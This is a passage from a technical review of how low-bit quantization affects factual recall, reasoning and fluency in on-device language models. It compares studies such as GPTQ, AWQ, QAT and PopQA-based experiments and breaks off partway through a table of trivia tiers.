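# Low-bit quantization and the loss of rare factual knowledge in on-device language models

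## How weights are rounded and what counts as a rare fact

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Each weight usually takes 16 bits when training ends. Quantization reduces this by storing each weight as one of a few allowed values. On-device models, which run on the phone itself and not on a company's servers, depend on quantization because phones have little spare memory and the processor has to fetch the weights again for every token it generates. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, found that on a desktop graphics card this fetching limits the speed of text generation more than the arithmetic does.

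Rounding a model's weights discards information. A common view is that the model loses factual knowledge first, especially rare facts, while its reasoning and fluency hold up. Whether that is true depends partly on how the weights are rounded and partly on what researchers count as a fact and which facts they count as rare.

### From a weight to a code

The simplest kind of quantization needs one extra number, the scale factor *s*, which sets the distance between neighbouring allowed values. The computer divides the weight *w* by *s*, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that whole number, the code:

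code = round(*w* / *s*), stored value = *s* × code

If the step size *s* is 0.02, a weight of 0.0371 is divided by 0.02 to give 1.855, which rounds to code 2. When the model uses the weight, the code is converted back to 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, an error of 0.0029. Every other weight between 0.03 and 0.05 also comes back as 0.04, so 0.031 and 0.049 become indistinguishable. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) note in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.01 here.

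Clipping is a second source of error. A bit width of *b* (the number of bits per weight) allows only 2^*b* codes, or sixteen at 4 bits (usually −8 to 7) and four at 2 bits. A weight beyond the range these codes cover gets the nearest end code, so at 4 bits with a step of *s* = 0.02, a weight of 0.30 comes back as 0.14. A larger step reduces clipping but increases rounding error. Many formats also add a zero point, which lets the codes cover a range not centred on zero. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, define it as the code that stands for zero.

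Lin and colleagues calculate the step by dividing the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign, by 2^(*b*−1). If that weight is −0.16, the step at 4 bits is 0.16 / 8 = 0.02, as in the example. At 2 bits it is 0.16 / 2 = 0.08. The weight 0.0371 is then less than half a step from zero, so it rounds to zero and contributes nothing.

A single outlier causes the same problem at 4 bits. If one weight in the group were −1.6, the step would grow to 0.2 and every weight smaller than 0.1 in magnitude would round to zero. Engineers therefore split each row into groups of neighbouring weights and give each group its own scale factor. Smaller groups confine an outlier's effect to fewer weights, but they need more scale factors, which also take memory. With 4-bit codes and a 16-bit scale factor, a group of 128 weights takes 128 × 4 + 16 = 528 bits, or 4.125 bits per weight. A group of 32 takes 4.5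 bits per weight.

The table carries the example through the bit widths that matter here and adds the memory for a model of 3 billion weights.

| Bit width | Allowed values | Step, if the largest weight is −0.16 | 0.0371 comes back as | Memory for the weights alone | With a 16-bit scale per 128 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (full precision) | – | – | about 0.0371 | 6 GB | – |
| 4 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.5 GB | 1.55 GB |
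| 3 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.13 GB | 1.17 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.75 GB | 0.80 GB |

Released models are close to the sizes this arithmetic predicts. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* lists a model with 27 billion weights at 54 GB in 16 bits and 14.1 GB in 4 bits, which is about 4.2 bits per weight. Phone formats can use fewer bits in parts of the model. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes one that uses 2 bits for some parts and more for others.

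The effect of group size depends on the bit width. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) rounded a model of 175 billion weights to 2 bits and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The full-precision model scored 8.34. The 2-bit version scored 9.58 with groups of 128 and 8.94 with groups of 32, though the smaller groups used roughly 0.4 extra bits per weight. Two papers that both report on 2-bit models may therefore have tested rather different things if their group sizes differed.

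### Rounding a finished model, or training it to be rounded

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a trained model's weights without retraining it. The simplest version applies the formula above to every weight. Better versions run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and choose the codes so that each layer's output stays close to the original. For a layer with weights W, rounded weights Ŵ and calibration inputs X, they try to minimize the squared difference between ŴX and WX. Because these methods mainly aim to preserve the layer's output, they may move a weight further than necessary if that reduces the output error.

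GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in turn, and after each step it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. Frantar and colleagues, who developed the method, calibrated it on 128 random excerpts of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. On the 175-billion-weight model at 3 bits, with one scale per row, plain rounding raised perplexity from 8.34 to about 7,300, making the model unusable, while GPTQ raised it to 8.68.

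AWQ is based on the observation that 1% or less of the weights matter far more than the rest, and that these are better identified by the size of their inputs than by their own size. When Lin and colleagues kept the 1% of channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits in a 3-bit model, perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.39, close to the 10.86 of the full-precision model. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights at 16 bits instead lowered it only to 22.37. Because mixing precisions is awkward for hardware, AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This reduces the effective rounding error on those weights as long as the largest weight in the group stays the same.

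*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NormalFloat, a format with unevenly spaced values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so the 4-bit version, NF4, places its sixteen allowed values densely near zero and sparsely further out, with each value covering about the same number of weights. Each weight is stored as a position in a fixed table of these values, and a scale factor for every 64 weights stretches the table to fit. Dettmers and colleagues used NF4 to train models further with less memory. They froze the 4-bit weights and trained a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of added 16-bit weights.

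If an input channel stays near zero throughout the calibration text, even large errors in its weights barely change the outputs, so no calibration method does much to prevent them. Those errors may then matter on other text that activates the channel. Zhao and colleagues took a model of about a billion weights that AWQ had rounded to 3 bits and made 560 altered weight matrices, each of which matched the full-precision outputs better on the calibration text. When each was tested separately on held-out text from the same source, 413 worsened perplexity. Obscure facts could plausibly be lost in this way, since 128 web excerpts will touch on very few of them. But the experiment measured perplexity, not recall, and the argument applies equally to any other ability that the sample leaves out.

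Quantization-aware training (QAT) instead simulates the rounding during training, so that the weights can settle where rounding does less harm. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if the weight moved a little. But as *StableQAT* (2026) explains, a small movement usually leaves the weight's code unchanged, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere and training gets no signal. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, applies the rounding when the model computes its output but ignores it when the error signal travels back. The resulting signal is wrong in detail but good enough to learn from.

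The gain from QAT can be large. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a phone-sized model from Meta with about a billion weights. Plain rounding to 4 bits in groups of 32 lowered its average benchmark score by 17 points, while QAT lowered it by 0.4. This comparison somewhat overstates QAT's advantage because the baseline was plain rounding rather than GPTQ or AWQ. The QAT run also used 80 billion tokens of text, about 5% of the full-precision training budget. Google's QAT run for Gemma 3 was short, at about 5,000 steps, and trained the model to match the unrounded model's predictions. It removed 54% of the increase in perplexity caused by rounding. Both runs produced a slightly different model rather than a rounded copy of the original, so we may learn little from a PTQ experiment about a phone model that went through QAT.

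### What counts as recalling a fact

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) defines a piece of factual knowledge as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, *born in*, Florence). Factual recall means producing the object from the weights alone, without a document, when a question supplies the subject and relation. The model computes the answer through the same long chain of multiplications as everything else it writes, rather than looking the triple up in a table, so rounding errors anywhere in the chain might affect the answer.

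However, a model can sometimes answer correctly without recalling the fact. Mallen and colleagues found that models can guess some relations from surface clues, such as a person's nationality from their name. When few answers are possible, models tend to give the most common one, such as red for a question about colour. A model with rounded weights may therefore keep its score on such questions even after it has lost the facts. Relations like a film's director or a book's author are harder to guess, so they make a better test.

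Reading comprehension is a different ability from recalling facts, because the answer is in the text the model is given. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. Their models did badly on questions about rare facts without help, but when given the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the same models did better on rare facts than on common ones.

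Reasoning is harder to test separately from knowledge. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) sort benchmarks into memorization (exact recall of names and dates), application (using general knowledge in a particular situation) and reasoning (working through several logical steps). They count trivia questions as memorization and school mathematics problems as reasoning, which few people would dispute. They also count ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, two sets of multiple-choice science questions, as reasoning, although a model that has forgotten the science will fail those too. Any finding that rounding hurts one ability more than another depends partly on this sorting. It also depends on the scoring, because random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, while guessing a name is almost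 never right. Zhou and colleagues therefore correct for chance before comparing scores.

Fluency, finally, is how well the model predicts ordinary text, usually measured by perplexity. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, use a closely related measure. They average how improbable each token in a document is under the model's predictions, and take the increase after rounding as the error. This average is a poor measure of factual errors because a wrong birthplace might affect only one or two tokens in a document of 512, the length they used.

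### Rare facts, hard questions and hazardous facts

A long-tail fact is a fact about something that rarely appears in training text. The name comes from the shape of the distribution, in which a few facts appear on a huge number of web pages and a very large number appear on hardly any. Researchers measure rarity in two main ways, which give slightly different results.

Kandpal and colleagues introduced the more direct one. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each document. Then, for each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the Dante question. The count is rough. Of 300 such documents they read, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still predicts recall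 well. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both subject and answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

A correlation of this kind could have another cause, since rare facts might also be harder to learn for other reasons. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run. This is good evidence that the documents themselves improve accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for rare facts, because the first model already did so poorly on those that its accuracy had little room to fall.

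The second measure is popularity. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions from the public database Wikidata that covers 16 kinds of relation, and ranked the subjects by the monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. Page views are a proxy for how often people write about a subject. They are easy to collect and, unlike document counts, work for models whose training text is private. Most experiments on quantization and rare facts therefore use popularity.

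Popularity is measured for the subject and not for the fact, however, so an obscure detail about a famous person counts as popular. Kandpal and colleagues tested a similar measure, the number of documents that mention the subject. It correlated with accuracy over all questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. They counted documents and not page views, so the result does not carry over directly, but it suggests that popularity is least reliable for the rarest facts. There is also no agreed threshold for rarity. Kandpal and colleagues at one point treat fewer than 100 relevant documents as rare, while Mallen and colleagues single out the 4,000 least popular questions in their set.

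Questions about rare facts are not necessarily hard. Kandpal and colleagues tested human raters on the same sort of question with the relevant text in front of them, and the raters did best on the rarest facts. This is probably because questions about obscure things tend to be simple and the articles about them tend to be short. The model struggles with these questions because it has seldom seen the facts. A puzzle can be very hard even if it involves only familiar facts.

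Whether a fact is rare is a separate question from whether it is hazardous, meaning that it would help someone do serious harm. The birthplace of a minor poet is rare and harmless. Some hazardous facts may well be just as rare, but others appear in ordinary textbooks and on thousands of web pages. Document counts and page views measure only exposure. Even if studies firmly established that rounding removes rare facts first, we would not know whether it removes hazardous ones until someone had counted how often those appear in the training text.

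## Whether quantization harms factual recall more than reasoning or fluency

People who say that quantization destroys facts first seldom give a bit width or explain how they measure the loss. A testable version of the claim is that when a finished model goes from 16 bits per weight to 4 or fewer, it loses a larger share of its correct answers on questions that need a stored fact than on problems that need several steps of reasoning, and its prediction of ordinary text worsens least. This version compares shares because comparing percentage points can give the opposite result. A model that drops from 10% to 5% on trivia and from 80% to 70% on mathematics loses twice as many points on mathematics, but it loses half of its correct trivia answers and only an eighth of its correct mathematics answers.

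The experiments do not support a general rule that quantization harms factual recall more than reasoning or fluency. At 4 bits, quantization with a good rounding method usually does little harm to either. At 3 bits and below, both tend to decline, and which declines more depends on the model, the tests and the unit used to measure the loss.

### Early compression studies

In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large studies of how compression affects stored knowledge. They thought perplexity was too general and ordinary benchmark scores too easy to game, so they chose LAMA, a collection of sentences with a word missing, such as the birthplace of an obscure composer. They used it to test BERT and its relatives, an older family of models that fill in blanks and do not write text.

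Rounding BERT-base to 8 bits with a simple form of PTQ that also rounds the intermediate values passing between layers hurt factual recall no more than common sense. The model's score fell from 30.3% to 11.5% on sentences based on Wikidata facts, a relative loss of 62%. On sentences that test common sense, such as "a joke makes you want to laugh", it fell from 16.3% to 6.0%, a relative loss of 63%.

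Losing this much at 8 bits is unusual, and the crude method is probably the cause, since more recent 8-bit models lose almost nothing. Most of the damage came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and held about three-quarters of the weights in question. When Namburi and colleagues rounded only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, the Wikidata score stayed at 29.9%. They also rounded two text-generating models with 7 billion weights, but scored them on yes-or-no questions and two-way common-sense choices. The study did not test below 8 bits or compare recall with reasoning.

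Pruning deletes weights instead of rounding them, so pruning results are poor evidence about quantization. They also conflict with each other. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score after a method called Wanda deleted half its weights. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) reported the reverse for a model with 70 billion weights. With half its weights pruned, that model kept 78% of its average reasoning score but only half of its score on questions that need stored facts.

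Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. This does not directly support the claim that quantization harms factual recall more than reasoning, because quantization leaves the number of weights unchanged. Pruning, which removes weights, is also more destructive. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that pruned models often answered science and common-sense questions with unrelated nonsense, and that quantization did less harm to reasoning.

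### Recall at 4 bits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured recall more directly in *Through a Compressed Lens*. They tested versions of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and BitsAndBytes, a widely used software library with its own 4-bit and 8-bit formats. Each version answered 9,696 questions about 26 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother.

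Quantization reduced accuracy modestly. Qwen2.5-7B answered 63.3% of the questions correctly at full precision and between 60.1% and 60.7% at 4 bits, depending on the method. Llama3-8B fell from 77.6% to about 72%, a relative loss of roughly 7%. At 8 bits, the two Qwen models lost at most a quarter of a percentage point.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that smaller models lose more, but their figures barely support this. At 4 bits, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model lost 2.5 to 3.2 points and the 14-billion-weight one lost 2.5 to 2.8. These ranges exclude a 4-bit GPTQ version of the larger model, which answered only 25.2% of the questions, against 73.1% at full precision. On another test in the same study, that version lost three points on one measure and gained almost five on another, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely than a real loss of knowledge this large.

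Quantization harmed recall of some relations more than others. Qwen2.5-7B named every capital city correctly at every bit width, but with BitsAndBytes at 4 bits, its accuracy on people's mothers fell from 39% to 32%, and on chief executives from 49% to 39%. Accuracy tended to fall more on relations where it was imperfect before quantization.

The other test used questions that chain two facts. To complete "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder (the first hop), and then his mother, Lula (the second hop). Wang and colleagues report that quantization reduced first-hop accuracy by as much as 30.08% and second-hop accuracy by 4.25% on average.

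That comparison is between a worst case and an average. The worst case appears to be AWQ on Qwen2.5-14B, where first-hop accuracy fell 10.5 points, from 35.2% to 24.7%. Averaged over all five rounded versions, first-hop accuracy fell by about 5% for the smaller Qwen model and 8% for the larger one, while second-hop accuracy fell by less than 1% for both. So the first hop did suffer more, but the gap was much smaller than in the headline figures. Both hops test recall, so the difference between them is not evidence that quantization damages recall more than reasoning.

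Some of these two-hop figures are also hard to trust. Llama3-8B got 7.8% of first hops right at full precision and 22.4% after AWQ rounded it to 4 bits. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise can occasionally help recall, but a threefold improvement looks more like a problem with the full-precision run. For both Qwen models, the 4-bit and 8-bit BitsAndBytes scores are identical to two decimal places on every measure, which suggests a recording error. Such an error would matter because Wang and colleagues conclude that BitsAndBytes preserves recall best. On the 9,696 single-fact questions, the 4-bit BitsAndBytes models scored within half a point of the AWQ models.

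Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, ranked the methods in the opposite order. Across five models with 7 to 72 billion weights and five tasks, the average 4-bit losses were 1.8% for AWQ, 2.7% for GPTQ and 6.9% for BitsAndBytes. The two studies may have used different formats, since Mekala and colleagues used NF4 while Wang and colleagues describe theirs as integer rounding. The tasks also differed. BitsAndBytes did worst at finding an item hidden in a very long document, where Llama-3.1-70B lost 59% on a multilingual version of the task. Qwen-2.5-72B, quantized the same way, improved slightly. This task doesn't require recalling stored facts, so some of the largest 4-bit losses on record are not evidence of forgetting.

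Only one of the five tasks, FActScore, tested recall. In it, a model writes biographies of 100 people from memory, and a scoring system checks the claims. The 4-bit methods lowered the score by 1.3 points (AWQ), 1.9 (GPTQ) and 2.1 (BitsAndBytes), but only the BitsAndBytes drop was statistically significant. Most of the decrease came from models declining to write anything checkable, which counts as zero. Llama-3.1-70B did this for 29% of the people at full precision and for 52% with BitsAndBytes. The lower scores therefore partly reflect fewer answers, and the models may or may not have lost factual knowledge.

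### A scaling law for each ability

None of this compares recall with reasoning on the same models. Zhou and colleagues did so on a large scale. They tested 293 combinations of model, bit width, group size and calibration set on 14 benchmarks, which they sorted into memorization, application and reasoning. They used 245 of these combinations, all from the Qwen3 family, to fit a formula for each group of benchmarks:

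−ln(Acc) = *A* × *N*^α × (log₂ *B*)^β × (log₂ *C*)^γ × *G*^δ

Acc is accuracy corrected for chance, *N* is the number of weights, *B* is the bit width, *C* is the number of calibration samples and *G* is the group size. The left-hand side is a loss that is zero for a perfect score and grows as accuracy falls. The more negative the exponent β is, the more reducing the bit width harms the ability being tested. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the fit on 42 combinations from the Llama-3 family.

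| Group of benchmarks | β on Qwen3 (95% interval) | β on Llama-3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | −0.964 (−1.078 to −0.849) | −1.596 (−1.756 to −1.437) |
| Application | −0.982 (−1.102 to −0.863) | −1.462 (−1.655 to −1.268) |
| Reasoning | −1.356 (−1.523 to −1.189) | −1.645 (−1.911 to −1.379) |

On Qwen3, reasoning is clearly the most sensitive to bit width. Going from 8 bits to 4 lowers log₂ *B* from 3 to 2, which multiplies the loss term by 1.5 raised to the size of the exponent, or 1.5^0.964 = 1.48 for memorization and 1.5^1.356 = 1.73 for reasoning. By this formula, a model that scored 50% on both at 8 bits would score 36% on memorization and 30% on reasoning at 4 bits.

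For Llama-3, Zhou and colleagues used only 3-bit and 4-bit models. The exponent for reasoning is only slightly larger in magnitude than the one for memorization, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the two.

The formula is more useful for ranking abilities than for predicting the size of a loss. For each Qwen3 model, only one of the 49 combinations used 8 bits, so the fit provides little information about the step from 8 to 4. When Wang and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ, its score fell from 63.2% at 8 bits to 60.1% at 4, a 1.11-fold rise in the loss term, well below 1.48. The fit for memorization also carried over poorly to the larger Qwen3-32B, which Zhou and colleagues had held out as a check. Its predictions were off by 9.5 points on average, compared with 5.6 for reasoning.

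Even if the formula were exact, reasoning could have a larger exponent than recall and still lose a smaller share of its accuracy. Suppose a model starts at 20% on trivia and 70% on reasoning, a plausible gap for a small model. Multiplying the loss terms by 1.48 for trivia and 1.73 for reasoning lowers the scores to 9% and 54%. The model then loses more than half of its trivia accuracy and less than a quarter of its reasoning accuracy, although reasoning drops by more percentage points.

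The estimates of γ are similar for memorization and reasoning, at −0.040 and −0.034 respectively on Qwen3 and −0.060 and −0.071 on Llama-3. Zhou and colleagues also argue that memorization is especially sensitive to the calibration set, because it is the only group whose interval for γ excludes zero. But reasoning scores are noisier, which is enough to explain why the interval for reasoning includes zero.

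The first version of the paper, from August 2025, has a different ranking, with memorization markedly more sensitive to quantization than "utilization", the term Zhou and colleagues then used for everything beyond recall. They had tested 384 combinations from OPT, an older family of models, and fitted accuracy directly as a power of log₂ *B*, with an exponent of 0.790 for memorization and 0.256 for utilization. Under this fit, going from 8 bits to 4 would reduce memorization accuracy by 27% ((2/3)^0.790 = 0.73) and utilization accuracy by 10% ((2/3)^0.256 = 0.90).

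The tests partly explain the gap in the first version. Its utilization tests were multiple-choice questions on common sense and science, with no mathematics, and the scores were not corrected for guessing. A weak model that scores 40% on questions with four options is only 15 points above chance. If it loses 27% of those 15 points, the same proportion that memorization lost, its score drops to 36%, a relative fall of only 10%. Guessing alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one reported.

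The current version is consistent with this. Its application group contains all the old utilization tests, now corrected for chance, and the group's exponent on Qwen3 is almost the same as the memorization exponent. But Zhou and colleagues also changed the models and the recall questions between versions, so the correction may not be the whole reason.

### Models that reason at length

There is reason to expect quantization to hurt reasoning models, because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer and small errors can build up across those steps. If a solution takes 50 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. Errors can't build up this way when a model recalls a single fact.

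Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, found little sign of this at 4 bits. They quantized models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, in groups of 128 weights, and tested them on mathematics, science and programming. With the better of AWQ and GPTQ, the 1.5-billion-weight model's average score fell 1.4 points from 48.7, and the 32-billion-weight model's fell 0.8 from 74.5. Those are small losses for models whose answers to competition problems can run to more than 10,000 tokens. Real models can also correct their mistakes, which the simple calculation does not account for.

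At 3 bits the losses became serious, especially for the smallest model, which is closest in size to what a phone can hold. It lost 10.7 points even with the better method, while the 32-billion-weight model lost 3.2.

Test difficulty mattered as much as model size. When the 7-billion-weight model was rounded to 3 bits with AWQ, its score fell from 45% to 30% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and from 91.4% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It lost a third of its correct answers on AIME and less than 3% on GSM8K, although both tests count as reasoning. A researcher comparing reasoning with trivia could therefore conclude that quantization spares reasoning if they used GSM8K, or the opposite if they used AIME.

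Liu and colleagues did not test recall. Zhang and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because three of their tests need mainly reasoning and the fourth, MuSiQue, needs stored facts as well. MuSiQue questions combine several facts, and the model had to answer them without any documents. These are the scores of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, rounded with GPTQ:

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Points lost at 3 bits | Share lost at 3 bits |
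|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 18.9 | 29% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 79.8 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 8.0 | 10% |
| Temporal Sequences (ordering events in time) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.6 | 1% |
| MuSiQue (several facts, no documents) | 13.3 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 65% |

This is the best evidence for the claim. The model had already lost 23% of its correct MuSiQue answers at 4 bits, while its average score on the other three tests had hardly changed. At 3 bits, it had lost almost two-thirds of its correct MuSiQue answers.

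But AIME fell more than twice as far in points. Zhou and colleagues' loss term gives the same order, rising 1.8-fold for AIME and 1.5-fold for MuSiQue. The claim therefore holds for this model in shares but not in points, and neither unit is the correct one for every purpose. Shares are the better measure of how many of a model's facts survive, and points of how many more wrong answers a user will see. MuSiQue is also an imperfect test of recall, since a model can keep all the facts and still fail to combine them.

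The smaller models in the study scored so low on MuSiQue at full precision that quantization could hardly lower their scores. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored zero, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 2.7. The 32B model's score rose to 4.0 with GPTQ at both 4 and 3 bits, presumably because of noise.

At the other extreme, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, lost nothing on MuSiQue at an average of 2.51 bits per weight. At 1.58 bits, its MuSiQue score fell from 17 to 14 and its reasoning average from 83.1 to 78.7. Both versions keep selected weights at higher precision, and Zhang and colleagues ran each only once. Still, the bit width at which an ability collapses seems to depend heavily on model size.

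*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Where this happens, the drop in a reasoning score overstates how much ability the model has lost. The tokens whose probabilities changed most after quantization included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which such models use when they begin to reconsider. Liu and colleagues found that outputs became noticeably longer only under more aggressive quantization, such as 3 bits, so the effect may be weaker in models that lose little accuracy.

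### Choosing an answer or writing one

Von Rad and colleagues report the clearest case of quantization harming reasoning more than factual recall. At 4 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 99.8% of its knowledge score with AWQ and 99.9% with GPTQ, but only 87% and 81% of its reasoning score, respectively.

All the knowledge questions in that comparison were multiple choice, whereas two of the three reasoning tests required the model to write out a solution. This probably accounts for some of the gap. A model can often pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer produce it, because it only has to rank that answer above a few alternatives. With AWQ, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost only 0.3% of its score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The closely related Llama3-8B lost about 7% of its score on Wang and colleagues' questions, where the model had to supply the answer. The questions were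 different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that multiple choice hides losses in recall. Even so, 7% is less than the 13% of its reasoning score that LLaMA-3.1-8B lost with AWQ.

Multiple-choice tests can hide losses in reasoning too. GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is the only multiple-choice reasoning test in the comparison, and von Rad and colleagues suggest that this is why it held up better under compression. With GPTQ, the model's score fell from 33.3% to 28.3%, which is 85% of the original score. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.3 points to 3.3, about 40% of the original margin.

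The averages also give a lot of weight to tests on which the model was already weak. With AWQ, the model kept 95% of its original score of 76.8% on GSM8K, but 73% of its original score of 30.2% on the harder MATH-500. Von Rad and colleagues average these retained percentages, so the eight points lost on MATH-500 lower the average far more than eight points lost on GSM8K would.

Studies disagree about what benchmarks test, as well as how to score them. Von Rad and colleagues count both MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge as tests of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues now classify both as tests of application, and the first version of their paper used ARC-Challenge to test utilization, which they contrasted with memorization. If a 4-bit model did badly on ARC-Challenge, von Rad and colleagues' labels would make that evidence that quantization harms factual recall more than other abilities,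 while the labels in that first version would make it evidence against this claim.

### Fluency

Quantization does little harm to fluency as measured by perplexity, the usual metric. In Frantar and colleagues' 3-bit test of GPTQ, perplexity rose by only 4%, from 8.34 to 8.68. Comparing this with a 23% loss on MuSiQue does not show that quantization harms factual recall more than fluency, because the two percentages measure different things.

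Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. An increase from 8.34 to 8.68 adds ln(8.68 / 8.34) = 0.04 to that average. If the damage were spread evenly, every token would become about 4% less probable, and a reader would probably notice nothing. Perplexity would also rise to 8.68 if one token in a hundred carried a specific fact and those tokens took all the damage. The −ln *p* of each would then rise by 4, making it about 55 times less probable, and most of those facts would be lost.

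A model whose perplexity rises only slightly after quantization may have lost many facts or none. Perplexity is no better a guide to reasoning. Zhang et al. and von Rad et al. both complain that compression research has relied too heavily on perplexity and simple benchmarks, which may help explain why the losses on hard problems received so little attention at first.

Fluency can also be judged from what a model writes. Mekala and colleagues had their models write short stories and used GPT-4o, a larger model, to rate them for coherence and consistency. Averaged over the rounding methods, coherence fell by 6.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 2% for the 32-billion-weight version, and rose slightly for the 72-billion-weight version. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 10%, excluding one 8-bit format that did almost no harm.

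These losses are larger than the one or two points that 4-bit rounding took off the biography scores, whereas the claim implies they should be smaller. But a coherent story needs more than fluent sentences. It also has to keep its events consistent over several hundred words, which may have more in common with reasoning than with predicting the next token.

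## Whether rare facts are lost first

At 4 bits, Llama3-8B lost 7% of its correct answers to Wang and colleagues' questions. The lost facts may have been of every kind or mainly obscure. Among the facts a model could recall before rounding, the rare ones seem more likely to be lost. But the model knew few rare facts to begin with, so losing them barely lowers its score. The results of two experiments seem to conflict mostly because the losses were counted differently. In one, accuracy fell least on questions about the least and most popular subjects. In the other, the most obscure facts were lost first.

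The worry about rare cases goes back to work on image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested compressed models on ImageNet. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in 637 of the 1,000 classes of photographs differed significantly from the overall change. The pruned and unpruned models disagreed mostly about atypical images, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression does the most harm in the long tail.

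The study found much milder effects from quantization than from pruning. Rounding to 8 bits affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method, but about 50 would appear affected by chance at the study's significance threshold. Many of the images that pruning affected were also unusual for reasons other than rarity. Human raters found a missing or wrong label on 20% of the affected images, against 9% of the others. The study gives a reason to look for uneven damage in language models, but it is weak evidence that rounding removes rare facts.

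### Losses by popularity

Chang and colleagues rounded Mistral-12B to 3 bits, once with AWQ and once with a 3-bit version of NormalFloat, and tested it on PopQA. They sorted the questions into eight groups by the subject's popularity. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for subjects with about 630 to 63,000 page views a month, which cover half of the questions. It fell least in the groups with the most and least popular subjects. Those two groups have only 112 and 133 questions, so one answer moves their accuracy by almost a point. But the other models in the study also tended to lose less on unpopular subjects.

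Web text showed a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues measured how unusual each document was by the average −ln *p* of its tokens, the logarithm of perplexity, under the full-precision Llama3-70B. In documents that averaged 4 or more, rounding to 3 bits added 0.14 with AWQ and 0.30 with GPTQ. Many documents that averaged 1 or less had large errors, averaging 0.67 with AWQ and 1.00 with GPTQ. They concluded that quantization affects long-tail examples less than others.

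### Losses by obscurity

Migdał reports the opposite order in *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*. He tested 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on 1,400 trivia questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The table gives the model's full-precision scores and the number of correct answers they imply for tiers of 200 questions.

| Tier | Example of what the model has to supply | Score at full precision | Correct answers out of 200 |
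|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The strait between Sicily and mainland Italy | 99.5% | 199 |
| 2 | Saturn's second-largest moon | 97.5% | 195 |
| 3 | The composer of the opera *Prince Igor* | 78.5% | 157 |
| 4 | The highest mountain in Oceania | 38% | 76 |
| 5 | The year the Norwegian Olympic Museum was founded | 10% | 20 |
| 6 | The research field of a little-known computer scientist | 3% | 6 |
| 7 | The year a bridge in a small Spanish town opened | 4% | 8 |

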